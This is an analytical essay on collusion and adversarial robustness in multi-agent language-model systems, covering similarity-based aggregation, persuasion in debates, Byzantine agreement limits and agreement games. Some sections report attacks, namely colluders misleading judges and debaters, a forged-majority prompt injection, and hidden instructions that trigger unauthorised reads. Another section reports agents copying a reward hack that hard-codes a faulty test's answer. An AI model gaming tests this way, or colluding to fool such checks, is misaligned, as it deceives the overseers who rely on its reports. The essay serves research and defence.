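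We can also compute a breakdown point for the workers. The highest combined score wins, and the maximum of ten numbers has a breakdown point of 1/10, the same as the mean. Adding a second colluder gives the attacker another chance at the highest score.

How often evaluators fail together depends partly on how different they are. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on models that grade other models' work, describes experiments in which attacks prepared on one open model succeeded on another 50% to 63% of the time. Committees of seven different models were the best defence in those experiments, cutting the success rate to as little as 10% to 19%. DecentLLMs also uses several different evaluators, so Wang and colleagues probably report much higher success rates partly because their attacks were rehearsed against the whole system.

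The survey also reports that models are easier to fool when they score an answer than when they compare two. In Jo's implementation, the evaluators give scores but read all the workers' answers in a single prompt, so a hostile answer might also affect how an evaluator reads the honest ones. Jo suggests letting evaluators debate if their scores vary widely, but debate may not help if the same answer has misled all of them.

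### More colluders, larger groups and more models

Wang and colleagues also varied the make-up of the group, using an attacker who knew the rule and the manager's model but not the honest answers. The attacker succeeded more often when the group had more colluders.

Adding agents helped less than one would expect from the arithmetic of voting. With a single agent, the attack always succeeded, because the manager used that agent's answer directly. As the group grew from five to twenty agents, with 20% always colluding, the attack's success rate fell only slightly. A larger group can make a vote safer because chance variation among the honest votes averages out, but a persuasive false answer misleads its readers regardless of how many other agents answer.

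Attack success also fell as the pool of models supplying the agents grew from two to eight. A larger pool makes it harder for the attacker to predict what the honest agents will write. This agrees with the results for committees of judges, but a defender can't count on new models to fail differently, because language models share many mistakes.

### SecMAS

SecMAS, the defence that Wang and colleagues propose, selects an answer by its similarity to the others, without asking any model whether it is good. It computes an embedding of each answer and then the cosine similarity of every pair, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. In a group of m agents with at most f colluders, each answer's score is the sum of its similarities to the m − f − 2 answers most like it. The manager receives the highest-scoring answer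 unchanged.

This is essentially Krum with cosine similarity in place of squared distance. For ten agents and f = 2, each answer is scored on its similarity to six neighbours. To score well, a colluder's answer has to resemble what the honest agents wrote, and being persuasive doesn't help.

A simplified case shows how closely the colluders' answers must resemble the honest ones. Suppose any two honest answers have a similarity of 0.8, so each honest answer scores 6 × 0.8 = 4.8. Two colluders send identical answers whose similarity to every honest answer is t. Each colluding answer's neighbours are the other colluding answer, with a similarity of 1, and five honest answers, so it scores 1 + 5t. It wins only if t is above 0.76, so it must be almost as similar to the honest answers as they are to one another.

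The same calculation gives a required similarity of 0.67 with three colluders and f = 3. This falls to 0.2 with four colluders and f = 4, because each score then covers four neighbours, and three of a colluder's four are copies of its own answer. The protection therefore weakens sharply just before colluders become a majority.

In the experiments, the search succeeded against SecMAS at most 2% of the time, even when the attacker knew everything and tailored its answers to the defence. Success remained very low with three colluders in ten. SecMAS also did not visibly reduce quality when there was no attack. Wang and colleagues measured quality by the similarity of the final solution to the reference, rescaled from 0 to 1. SecMAS scored between 0.88 and 0.90 in the five areas, and none of the differences from the other rules was statistically significant.

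### What the theorem guarantees

Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the similarity between the answer SecMAS returns and the correct one. They assume that honest answers cluster around the correct answer. For any ε between 0 and 1, an honest answer has a similarity to the correct one above 1 − ε with probability greater than

1 − exp(−ε²/2σ²),

where σ describes how widely honest answers spread. The theorem then states that, with probability greater than 1 − m·exp(−ε²/2σ²), the returned answer's similarity to the correct one is greater than

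1 − C²ε, where C = 1 + 2√((m − f − 2)/(m − 2f − 1)).

The proof starts with the case where every honest answer is within ε of the correct one. The quantity √(1 − similarity) behaves like a distance, so two honest answers are at most 2√ε apart and their similarity is at least 1 − 4ε. Every honest answer therefore scores highly, and a colluder can win only by matching that score. At most f − 1 of the colluder's neighbours can be other colluders, so at least m − 2f − 1 are honest, and at least one of their answers must be very similar to the colluder's. Adding the distance from that honest answer to the correct one gives C.

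The next table gives the results for ten agents. The last two columns show the similarity that the theorem guarantees if every honest answer's similarity to the correct answer is above 0.99 or above 0.95, respectively.

| Colluders allowed for (f) | Neighbours counted | C² | Guarantee at 0.99 | Guarantee at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 9.0 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 6 | 10.2 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 5 | 12.8 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
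| 4 | 4 | 25.0 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

The guarantee is useful only if honest answers are nearly the same, and in the experiments they probably weren't. A quality score of 0.89 corresponds to an average similarity of 0.78 between the final solution and the reference. If individual answers are about that close to the correct ones, ε is 0.22, and with two colluders the theorem guarantees only a similarity of at least −1.24, which is always true because similarity can't be below −1.

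For the theorem to guarantee a similarity of 0.9 with 95% probability against two colluders, σ would have to be about 0.003. At least half of all honest answers would then have a similarity above 0.996 to the correct one. Wang and colleagues measured these similarities and describe them as concentrated around a relatively high value, but this guarantee requires them to be extremely high.

A second bound, for targeted attacks, limits how similar the returned answer can be to the attacker's chosen one. It is somewhat easier to satisfy. If the chosen answer has a similarity of 0.3 to the correct one, roughly as in the experiments, the bound excludes an exact match when honest answers have similarities above about 0.93, which is still well above 0.78. The theorems therefore don't explain the near-zero success rates observed in the experiments.

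Even a strong bound on similarity would not guarantee a correct answer. Two medical recommendations that differ only in the dose may have almost identical embeddings, and the theorem allows SecMAS to return a colluder's answer if it is similar enough. The experiments hardly tested this weakness. In untargeted attacks, the grading model scored drafts higher when their results were further from the correct answer, and in targeted attacks, the false solutions were meant to differ substantially from the truth. Both choices led the search away from small but decisive changes, which are the hardest for a similarity rule to catch. Baruch and colleagues used such changes to defeat Krum in federated learning.

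### Choosing f

The designer has to choose f without knowing how many agents collude. Wang and colleagues tried values of f from 1 to 4 with two colluders present. SecMAS was vulnerable at f = 1 and secure from f = 2 upwards, and the quality of its answers hardly changed. Wang and colleagues recommend the cautious setting f = m/2 − 1, which is 4 for a group of ten.

The mathematics supports that advice, since overestimating f does little harm. The value of 25 for C² applies when there really are four colluders. If f is set to 4 but only two agents collude, at least three of a colluder's four neighbours are honest, and the same proof gives a C² of about 11.

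The failure at f = 1 is harder to explain. With this setting, SecMAS counts seven neighbours for each answer, and even with two colluders present, each honest answer can still have seven honest neighbours. The proof therefore still applies and gives a C² of 10.0, slightly better than the 10.2 at f = 2. In the simplified case above, colluding is also slightly harder at f = 1. The failure must come from something that neither calculation captures, which is another reason to treat the safe settings as experimental findings.

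No value of f helps if colluders are a majority in one group. Wang and colleagues put two colluders in a random group, but an attacker who controls six of the forty agents (15%) and can choose where they go could put all six in one group of ten and hold a 60% majority there.

### When honest answers don't cluster

The honest agents in these experiments could solve their tasks, which is the most favourable case for any rule that relies on agreement. Wang and colleagues kept only tasks whose solutions a second model had confirmed, and without an attack, the judge found no errors in SecMAS's final solutions.

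Like a plurality vote, SecMAS tolerates fewer colluders when honest agents share a mistake. Suppose five of eight honest agents are right and three share a mistake. Two colluders copy one of the mistaken answers word for word. Take the similarity between differently worded answers to be 0.9 if they agree and 0.6 if they don't. With f = 2, each right answer has four neighbours at 0.9 and two at 0.6, for a score of 4.8. The copied answer has two neighbours at 1, two at 0.9 and two at 0.6, for a score of 5.0. SecMAS therefore returns the mistake, even though only a fifth of the group colluded.

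Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks might succeed where honest answers vary a lot in quality. They designed both the defence and the attacks on it, and their search was modest, with settings that allow 116 sets of candidate answers for each subtask. Krum also withstood its designers' attacks, but several groups broke it two years later. One of those groups included Neil Gong, who also helped design SecMAS.

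Text may be harder to attack than gradients, because a wrong answer has to differ in meaning from a correct one and a small bias can't build up over thousands of rounds. SecMAS seems much safer than the alternatives in the setting where Wang and colleagues tested it. We would learn much more from an independent attack that aims for small but decisive errors on harder tasks than from further runs of the same search.

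When honest agents know different things, the outlier may be the one that is right. Brito and Baquero looked at 21 questions that a group with divided evidence had answered correctly. When they removed an essential specialist, 10 of the answers became wrong. If nine agents read a contract and conclude that it is valid, but a tenth has also seen the amendment that cancels it, SecMAS returns one of the nine wrong answers even with no attacker present.

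The groups that Wang and colleagues tested largely avoid this problem, because all ten agents work on the same subtask in the same role. When the evidence is divided among agents, a model-written summary has an advantage because it can include a fact that only one agent reports. Wolf and colleagues got their 92.8% with a divided passage, the setting in which one dishonest agent did the most damage. A rule that lets one well-informed agent overturn the majority also lets a colluder do so, unless the system can check the evidence, for instance by requesting the amendment.

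## Does discussion make a group easier to capture?

In multi-agent debate, each agent answers a question on its own, then reads the other agents' answers and reasoning and revises its answer. After a few rounds, the group votes or another model decides. Designers hope the agents will catch one another's mistakes, but colluders can use the exchange to persuade honest agents and so influence more than their own votes.

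### A simple model of persuasion

Suppose a fraction α of a large group colludes on one wrong answer and every honest agent starts out right. Discussion then moves a share c of the honest agents to the colluders' answer. The wrong answer gets α + (1 − α)c of the votes and the right one gets (1 − α)(1 − c), so the colluders win when

α > (1 − 2c) / (2 − 2c).

Without persuasion, the threshold is 1/2, as in an ordinary vote among perfect agents. It falls to 0.375 at c = 0.2 and 0.29 at c = 0.3. At c = 0.5 it is zero, because the honest agents split evenly and a single colluder gives the wrong answer a majority. Persuasion has a large effect because each persuaded agent removes a vote from the right answer and adds one to the wrong answer.

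The next table shows the outcomes, in rounded percentages, for a group of ten in which each honest agent changes sides independently with probability 0.2. Without discussion, the right answer would win in every row.

| Colluders among ten | Right | Tie | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 80 | 15 | 6 |
| 3 | 58 | 28 | 15 |
| 4 | 26 | 39 | 34 |

In practice, c depends on the number of colluders and on how honest agents decide whom to believe. Suppose each honest agent copies one randomly chosen participant in every round, while the colluders never change their answer. After R rounds, the right answer's share of the votes is (1 − α)^(R+1). The threshold falls from 0.29 after one round to 0.21 after two and 0.16 after three, so longer discussions favour the colluders.

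But if each honest agent adopts the group's most common answer, a correct majority stays correct for any number of rounds, and honest agents that were wrong join it. Conformity therefore protects the group as long as most agents start with the correct answer and the colluders can't fake a majority.

### One persuasive agent

Amayuelas and colleagues measured persuasion in groups of three with one adversary, on four tests covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. They gave the adversary a wrong answer to argue for over three rounds. The agents gave their first answers separately, so the change in the vote between the first and last rounds measures the effect of the discussion.

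With GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, discussion lowered the accuracy of the vote by 20 to 30 percentage points, depending on the test, and raised the share of honest agents that gave the adversary's answer by 28 to 40 points. With three small open models, accuracy fell by 9 to 25 points. With GPT-4o, a stronger model, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 9, and honest agents moved away from the adversary's answer on all four tests.

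Better arguments made the attack stronger. When the adversary wrote several arguments and another model picked the most convincing, GPT-3.5's loss on the misconceptions test grew from 26 to 32 points, and GPT-4o went from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 5. Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) report in *When collaboration fails* that giving the adversary retrieved documents can also strengthen the attack, even when the documents are poor, because they make a flawed argument look better supported. Amayuelas and colleagues warned the honest agents that someone might mislead them, which helped with most models but not all.

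An adversary does more harm if it argues against the right answer as well as for a wrong one. In Wolf and colleagues' reading test, the system was right 97.4% of the time when all six agents advising the last one could read the whole passage. One agent that argued for a wrong option lowered this only to 96.4%, but one that also argued against the right option lowered it to 87.8%. With three such agents among the six, accuracy was between 23% and 64%, depending on their positions.

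In the harder setting, where each agent had only part of the passage, Wolf and colleagues also removed the dishonest agent along with its part. Accuracy rose by 15 to 45 points, so the false arguments had lowered accuracy more than the missing text did. One defence sorted the arguments into two groups by similarity and discarded the smaller group. It raised accuracy from 44% to 82% in the worst case, but it works only if the honest arguments form the larger group.

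An attacker can also fake a majority. In *MAD-SPEAR* (Cui and Du, 2025), planted instructions made one agent in a group of four write its message as if it came from several agents who all gave the same wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 26.67% on one set of mathematics problems and from 86.67% to 46.67% on a test of logical fallacies. Cutting the compromised share to one agent in six did not help, and a fourth round of discussion made things worse.

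These percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each set had very few questions. The compromised agent also ran on a stronger model than the other three. Groups of only the weaker model did much worse at mathematics even without an attack, so part of the drop may come from losing the best solver. In a group of identical models, which has no stronger solver to lose, accuracy on logical fallacies fell less, from 94% to 78%. Software can block the forgery by recording each message's sender outside the text and accepting only one answer per sender.

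### Groups that resist persuasion

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MADBench*, found honest agents much harder to mislead. They tested debates among five agents, mostly running on GPT-4o. Even when three of the five colluded, only 3.26% of the honest agents that started out right switched to a wrong answer. If c is 0.0326, the threshold in the simple model is 0.48, so discussion makes little difference.

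Three colluders in five would win any majority vote, but in these experiments a coordinating model read the final responses and chose the answer. The attack turned only 28.30% of otherwise correct answers into wrong ones. Debate also helped when the attacker planted a false document in the material that an agent searched. That attack succeeded 74% as often as it did against a single agent.

In one set of tests, however, a file or an email contained hidden instructions to read something off limits, and unauthorised reads or changes were 1.93 times as common in debates as with a single agent. Some of this increase arises because Liu and colleagues counted a failure if even one agent misbehaved. If each of five agents independently obeys a hidden instruction 10% of the time, at least one obeys it 41% of the time. An answer usually needs a majority, but an action that any one of n agents can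 take alone has a breakdown point of 1/n, however good the discussion is.

These results probably differ from the earlier ones because of whether honest agents can check what they read. The last agent in Wolf and colleagues' reading test could not check what it read, but an agent that has already worked out its own answer can compare it with the others' arguments. Cui and Du observed that when other agents disagreed, models trained to reason at length trusted their own first answers more than ordinary models did.

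### Errors that spread

Agents often build on one another's work without first forming their own answer, for example when one agent writes a plan and others carry it out. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a single false claim in such teams and modelled its spread like a disease. If sᵢ is the probability that agent i has accepted the claim, then in each round

new sᵢ = (1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)(1 − Π(1 − βsⱼ)),

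where the product runs over every agent j whose messages agent i reads. Here β is the chance that one message passes the claim on, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it. A small error grows at first if βρ > δ, where ρ measures how densely the agents are connected. For ten agents that all read one another, ρ is 9, so β needs to be only slightly more than a ninth of δ.

For decentralised teams, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. With these values, a claim that starts with one agent in a fully connected group of ten would reach each of the others with probability 0.37 after one round and about 0.87 after two. In the experiments, the claim eventually reached between 82% and 100% of the agents, depending on how they were connected.

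The model overstates the risk in debates because only the false claim spreads in it. Agents can drop that claim, but they can't persuade each other of a true one. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, measured much weaker growth when six different agents answered factual questions over five rounds. The reproduction number, roughly the number of new false claims each existing one leads to, was 1.08. External fact-checking and giving less weight to unreliable agents together lowered it to 0.81, and errors die out when it is below 1.

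### Cheating that spreads

Bad conduct can spread too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one faulty test always rejected correct code. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests. An honest agent could fail the test or report it, while a cheating agent wrote code that returned the faulty test's expected answer.

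Agents running on GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, the record still contained a method that passed the test, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats also cheated.

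Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and another 64 always submitted honest code. In the networks where the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

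The planted cheater made up less than half a percent of each network, but it did not cause all the cheating. Some agents cheated before any neighbour had, and a separate experiment found that seeing honest teammates fail the test also led agents to cheat. Neighbours may have cheated for the same reason, without copying one another. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the 30% is not a general rate of spread.

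The model also made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. Warnings from honest agents helped the more susceptible model if they came early enough. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they received no warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. In the large networks, warnings held cheating to 12%. But once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

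The number of colluders, f, can grow while the system runs, because an agent that copies a cheat no longer follows the protocol, even though it hasn't joined a conspiracy.

### Committed minorities

Colluders who never give way may not need good arguments. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied this with a game in which randomly paired agents each choose a name, gaining points if the names match and losing points if they don't. Each agent sees only its own last few rounds. After a match it almost always repeats the name, and after a mismatch it usually switches to its partner's.

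The researchers started with populations in which every agent used the same name, then introduced agents that always used another one. They counted how many of these agents it took to convert the whole population. In the table, the favoured name is the one of the two that the models settled on more often.

| Model | Population | Needed to overturn the favoured name | Needed to overturn the other name |
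|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means the Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the less favoured name without any outside pressure. For comparison, Ashery and colleagues cite theoretical estimates of 10% to 40% for the critical share and an experiment with people that found 25%.

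These figures don't carry over directly to factual questions. The game has no right answer and rewards agreement, so an agent that gives in is playing well. The populations could also have 30 rounds or more to change, while most debates last two or three. The figures are a better guide to choices that are mostly a matter of convention, such as which file format a group of agents uses. Even for these choices, an attacker who pushes the group towards something the model already favours may need very few agents.

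An honest agent can have the same effect by being stubborn. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models debated which diseases plants had, based on photographs. One of them, Grok-4.20, changed only 1.3% of its verdicts and was among the less accurate. Even so, its reasoning was the stated cause of 324 changes of verdict by another model, Qwen-VL, so an agent's influence in a debate is a poor sign of whether it is right.

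### Discussion or separate answers?

Discussion can still be worthwhile if it corrects more answers than it spoils. Suppose a share p of the honest agents start out right. Discussion spoils a share c of their answers and corrects a share r of the wrong ones. The share that is right then becomes p(1 − c) + (1 − p)r, which is higher than p only if

p < r / (c + r).

With c = 0.1 and r = 0.3, discussion helps when fewer than 75% of the honest agents start out right, and hurts when more do. Discussion therefore tends to help most on hard questions, if right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones.

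In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured both rates in groups of ten agents with no attacker. The agents were copies of one small open model and had two chances to revise their answers before a vote. In a second condition, each agent revised its answer without seeing the others', and the group then voted the same way. The table gives percentages, and its fourth column applies the formula above to the measured rates.

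| Model and test | Right answers dropped in debate | Wrong answers corrected in debate | Debate helps if p is below | Vote after debate | Vote after revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 6.9 | 18.8 | 73 | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| Ministral, mathematics | 70.0 | 10.7 | 13 | 20.7 | 48.3 |
| Llama, mathematics | 10.9 | 8.0 | 42 | 39.3 | 41.0 |
| Qwen, hard exam questions | 12.9 | 18.9 | 59 | 60.7 | 66.7 |
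| Ministral, hard exam questions | 14.8 | 17.7 | 54 | 62.0 | 65.3 |
| Llama, hard exam questions | 21.4 | 15.8 | 42 | 45.0 | 47.7 |

Debate scored lower in all six comparisons, though the differences for Llama could be due to chance. It also used two to three times as much text. Some agents might have dropped right answers even when revising alone, so the other agents may not have caused all of the losses. These models have only seven or eight billion parameters, and larger ones may argue and judge better.

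Debate also made agreement less informative. On the hard exam questions, an average of 90% of Qwen agents agreed after debating, compared with 82% after revising alone, even though the debating group was less accurate. Requiring a supermajority before returning an answer gives much less protection if the agents have talked first, because high agreement may only mean that they copied one another.

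One response is to listen to dissenters. *Minority Sentinel* (He, 2026) found that when three different models debated and remained split, the minority was right about a quarter of the time. A classifier trained on records of debates decided when to overrule the majority, and 81.2% of its reversals were correct. However, if a single colluder could learn which patterns the classifier looks for, it could get the majority overruled without any allies.

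More rounds rarely help against an attacker. Amayuelas and colleagues ran debates of up to nine rounds, but the honest agents did not return to the right answer once they had left it. More rounds can help if agents check their own work or bring in new evidence. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, agents that revised alone tended to become more accurate from round to round.

Adding honest agents helps more reliably, because it lowers the colluding fraction. When Amayuelas and colleagues enlarged a group with one adversary from two agents to six, final accuracy rose, although accuracy still fell from round to round. Much of this benefit disappears if the attacker's share grows with the group, or if one colluder can pose as several agents. Agents can conform even when they read only a few others. In the mathematics debates of Bertalanič and Fortuna, Qwen agents adopted the most common answer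 69% of the time when they read two others and 73% when they read all nine.

A system can reduce the risk by recording the agents' separate answers first and opening a discussion only if the vote is close. If seven of ten agents are right and three collude, the first vote is seven to three, so there is no discussion in which the colluders could argue. They can still argue on questions that divide the honest agents, where they need to persuade fewer agents to change the result.

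## What changes when agents must agree without a trusted aggregator?

In the systems described so far, one program usually collects the outputs and applies the rule, and everyone accepts the result. Sometimes no such program exists, for example when ten companies each run one agent and none wants another to count the votes. Each agent must then collect the others' messages and apply the rule itself. This lets colluders send different messages to different agents.

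Suppose ten agents vote on whether to approve a payment. Of the eight honest agents, four are in favour and four are against. Each of the two colluders sends a yes to the four in favour and a no to the four against. The first four count six votes to four for the payment, and the other four count six to four against it. All eight applied majority rule correctly, but they disagree about what the group decided. With a trusted aggregator, each colluder could have cast only one vote, and everyone would have received the same result.

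### The one-third limit

Computer scientists call this problem Byzantine agreement. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) showed that three computers cannot guarantee agreement if one of them is faulty, although engineers had generally assumed that they could. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals who communicate by messenger must agree on whether to attack a city, and some of them may be traitors.

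In their formulation, one agent sends an order to all the others, and a protocol must meet two conditions:

- All honest receivers follow the same order.
- If the sender is honest, they follow the order it sent.

To hold a vote, the agents run the protocol once for each agent, with that agent's vote as the order. All honest agents then have the same list of votes and can apply the same rule to it.

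If one of three agents may be colluding, they cannot guarantee both that honest receivers agree and that they follow an honest sender. Let A be the sender and B and C the receivers. Suppose A is honest and sends "approve" to both, but C colludes and tells B that A sent "reject". B must approve, because A is honest. Now suppose C is honest and A colludes, sending "approve" to B and "reject" to C. C truthfully tells B that it received "reject". B has received the same messages as before, so it approves again. The same argument with B and C exchanged shows that C must follow the "reject" it received. So when A colludes, B approves and C rejects, although both are honest.

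This argument covers only a short exchange of messages, and Lamport and colleagues themselves advise readers to be suspicious of such informal reasoning. *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems* (Fischer, Lynch and Merritt, 1986) gives a short proof that covers exchanges of any length. In that proof, each agent starts with a vote of 0 or 1. The honest agents must all output the same value, and if they all start with the same vote, they must output that vote.

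We can connect two copies of each agent's program in a ring, in the order A, B, C, A′, B′, C′, and start A, B and C with 0 and the other three with 1. Any two neighbours in the ring receive the same messages as they would in a group of three whose third member colludes by simulating the other four programs. B and C both start with 0, so C must output 0. A′ and B′ both start with 1, so A′ must output 1. But C and A′ are also neighbours, so they must output the same value. This is a contradiction, so no such protocol exists.

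The limit carries over to larger groups. If nine agents could tolerate three colluders, three computers could each run three of the nine agents and so tolerate one colluder among themselves, which is impossible. In general, agreement requires

n ≥ 3f + 1.

Ten agents can therefore tolerate three colluders, compared with four when a trusted aggregator takes the median.

Four agents are enough to tolerate one colluder. One agent, the sender, gives an order to the other three. Each receiver tells the other two what it received, then follows the majority of the three orders it has seen. If one receiver colludes, the other two each have two copies of the true order and at most one false order. If the sender colludes, all the receivers are honest, so they see the same three orders and reach the same result.

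With more colluders, agents must also relay the messages that were relayed to them. For ten agents and three colluders, the method of Lamport and colleagues takes four rounds and about 3,600 messages to establish what a single agent said. Ordinary software can relay the messages without calling a language model, so this takes less computation than it might seem.

Even when the agents agree on the list, three of the ten votes may still be false, so the thresholds for votes and medians apply as before. Lamport and colleagues were not worried about this, because a few traitors can change a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and then neither decision "could be called bad". That reasoning works for a battle plan but not for a question with a right answer, because an even split among honest agents doesn't make the wrong answer acceptable.

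### What signatures, time limits and weaker goals change

The proof assumes that colluders can misreport what others said, which digital signatures prevent. If A signs its orders, C cannot show B a signed "reject" that A never sent. If A signs two different orders, B and C can compare them, discover the conflict and fall back on a default such as rejecting the payment. Lamport and colleagues showed that with unforgeable messages, the honest agents can agree on what a sender said however many colluders there are. Taking a majority vote on the resulting list still requires an honest majority, which is consistent with the 2f + 1 agents that Pease and colleagues give as sufficient with signatures. For ten agents, signatures raise the tolerance from three colluders to four. A signature proves who sent a message, but colluders can still sign false messages.

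Settling for approximate agreement does not lower the limit. Suppose three agents, one of them a colluder, had a protocol that made honest receivers choose times within ten minutes of each other and within ten minutes of an honest sender's time. They could use 1:00 to mean "approve" and 2:00 to mean "reject". A receiver would approve if its time was 1:10 or earlier and reject if it was 1:50 or later. If its time fell in between, it would copy the other receiver's decision, or reject if the other was also undecided. Two honest receivers' times would be at most ten minutes apart, so they could never lead to opposite decisions. The group would then reach exact agreement, which is impossible for three agents with one colluder.

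The limit of 3f + 1 also assumes that messages arrive within a known time. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proved that without such a time limit, any protocol may fail to finish even if only one agent is faulty. The other agents cannot tell whether a silent agent has stopped or is only slow. If they wait, they may wait forever, and if they go ahead, they may contradict a decision the silent agent has already made. As the lecture notes in Harvard's *Fischer-Lynch-Paterson impossibility* explain, no algorithm can cope with every possible single failure, though not every failure stalls the group.

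Systems of language model agents need a time limit, and it has to be generous because some models take much longer to answer than others. If the limit is too short, slow honest agents count as faulty, and the system can tolerate fewer colluding agents.

Some tasks need only part of the group to act together, and these can tolerate more colluders. Mao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *IBGP*, study tasks that succeed if at least k honest agents act, but go wrong if only a few do. In each round, a willing agent repeats its announcement that it will act only if it has heard from at least k + f willing agents, where f is the number of colluders, so at least k of them must be honest. After the last round, a willing agent acts if it has heard from at least k others. Colluders can cause a harmful partial action only by misleading some agents just before the end, so the protocol keeps the number of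 rounds random and secret. By these thresholds, a task that needs two of ten agents can tolerate four colluders, though there is a small chance that they guess the last round and cause a partial action.

### Protocols with a leader

Practical protocols often reduce the number of messages by having a leader propose an output, and they start again with a new leader if the others reject it. Jo describes two such systems for language model agents. In BlockAgents, the first evaluator to publish a valid record of its assessments becomes the leader, and the other evaluators debate the proposal and must approve it by a majority. In Trusted MultiLLMN, each round has a different leader. The others compare its answer with their own and vote for it only if they think it is better, and votes from agents with a good reputation count for more. The proposal needs more than two thirds of the voting weight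 to pass.

Suppose three of ten agents collude and the group picks leaders at random, without repeats. The first leader is a colluder 30% of the time, but the first three are all colluders only once in 120 cases. On average, colluding leaders waste about 0.4 turns before an honest agent takes over.

An adaptive attacker that knows the order of leaders and can take over any three agents doesn't have to rely on luck, because it can choose the first three. In Jo's simulation of a protocol like BlockAgents, each leader gets up to three rounds, so these three leaders would waste nine rounds. If the attacker can also give up one agent and take over another, it can corrupt each leader in turn and stall the group indefinitely, without ever controlling more than one agent in ten. Choosing each leader at random just before its turn would help, because the attacker would have less time to act.

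The way a system chooses its leader can favour the attacker. In BlockAgents, a colluder can make up its assessments without waiting for a model to read the answers, so it may often publish first unless other rules prevent this. In Trusted MultiLLMN, the attacker's share of the voting weight matters more than its share of the agents. If two of ten agents hold 35% of the weight, they can block every proposal.

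A colluding leader cannot get a wrong answer accepted alone. If three of ten equally weighted agents collude, a two-thirds rule requires seven votes, so the leader has to persuade four honest agents. Delaying agreement is therefore easier than getting a wrong answer accepted. DecentLLMs has no leader, so an attacker can't benefit from knowing which agent would lead next.

### Language models in an agreement game

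The theorems show what a well-designed protocol can achieve, but language models that are simply told to agree do much worse. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer gave each agent a random number from 0 to 50 and asked the group to settle on one number. The agents had no preference about which number they chose. In every round, each agent sent all the others a number and a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds of all agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds without a result.

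With no attacker, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement, meaning that all the agents held the same number and it was one of their starting numbers. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time and groups of sixteen 33.3%. A simple program that has every agent adopt the lowest starting number would have done better than any of these groups, because all the agents would agree after one round.

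Berdoz and colleagues then put one to four hostile agents alongside eight honest ones, all running on the larger model, with 25 runs for each number of attackers. Valid agreement became much rarer, and nearly all the failures were timeouts rather than agreement on an invalid result. Some of the drop may come from the instructions, which warned the honest agents that others might be hostile. Even with no attacker present, this warning lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

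The stopping rule also made timeouts more likely. Hostile agents count toward the total but can refuse to vote to stop, so the honest agents have to supply all the votes.

| Hostile agents | All agents | Votes needed to stop | Honest agents that can hold out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 0 |

Once a third of the agents are hostile, a two-thirds vote needs every honest agent. In groups this small, rounding up the required votes means that three hostile agents out of eleven are enough. A single honest agent that isn't sure the group has agreed can then keep the game going until it times out. But the voting rule can't explain the collapse with one hostile agent, because the vote could still pass without two of the honest agents. In those runs, the honest agents must have failed to settle on a number or to notice that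 they had.

### Trimming the numbers before the model sees them

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, by Anand and Pappas, describes a similar game that ran for a fixed number of rounds, with no vote to stop. The group succeeded if all honest agents held the same number at the end. The fifteen honest agents ran on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, and saw only the numbers from the previous round. The colluders had instructions to keep the honest agents from agreeing, with some pushing towards 50 and others towards 0.

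With fifteen honest agents, a suitable protocol can guarantee agreement against up to seven colluders, since the total of 22 agents is 3 × 7 + 1. The agents often failed to reach agreement against far fewer. Anand and Pappas then added a filter that sorts the numbers each honest agent receives, removes the f lowest and f highest, and passes the rest to the model. The next table gives the percentage of runs that ended in agreement, out of ten runs per figure. Temperature is a setting that makes a model's output more random when raised.

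| Temperature | Filter | No colluders | 2 colluders | 4 colluders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Off | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| 0.3 | On | – | 100 | 100 |
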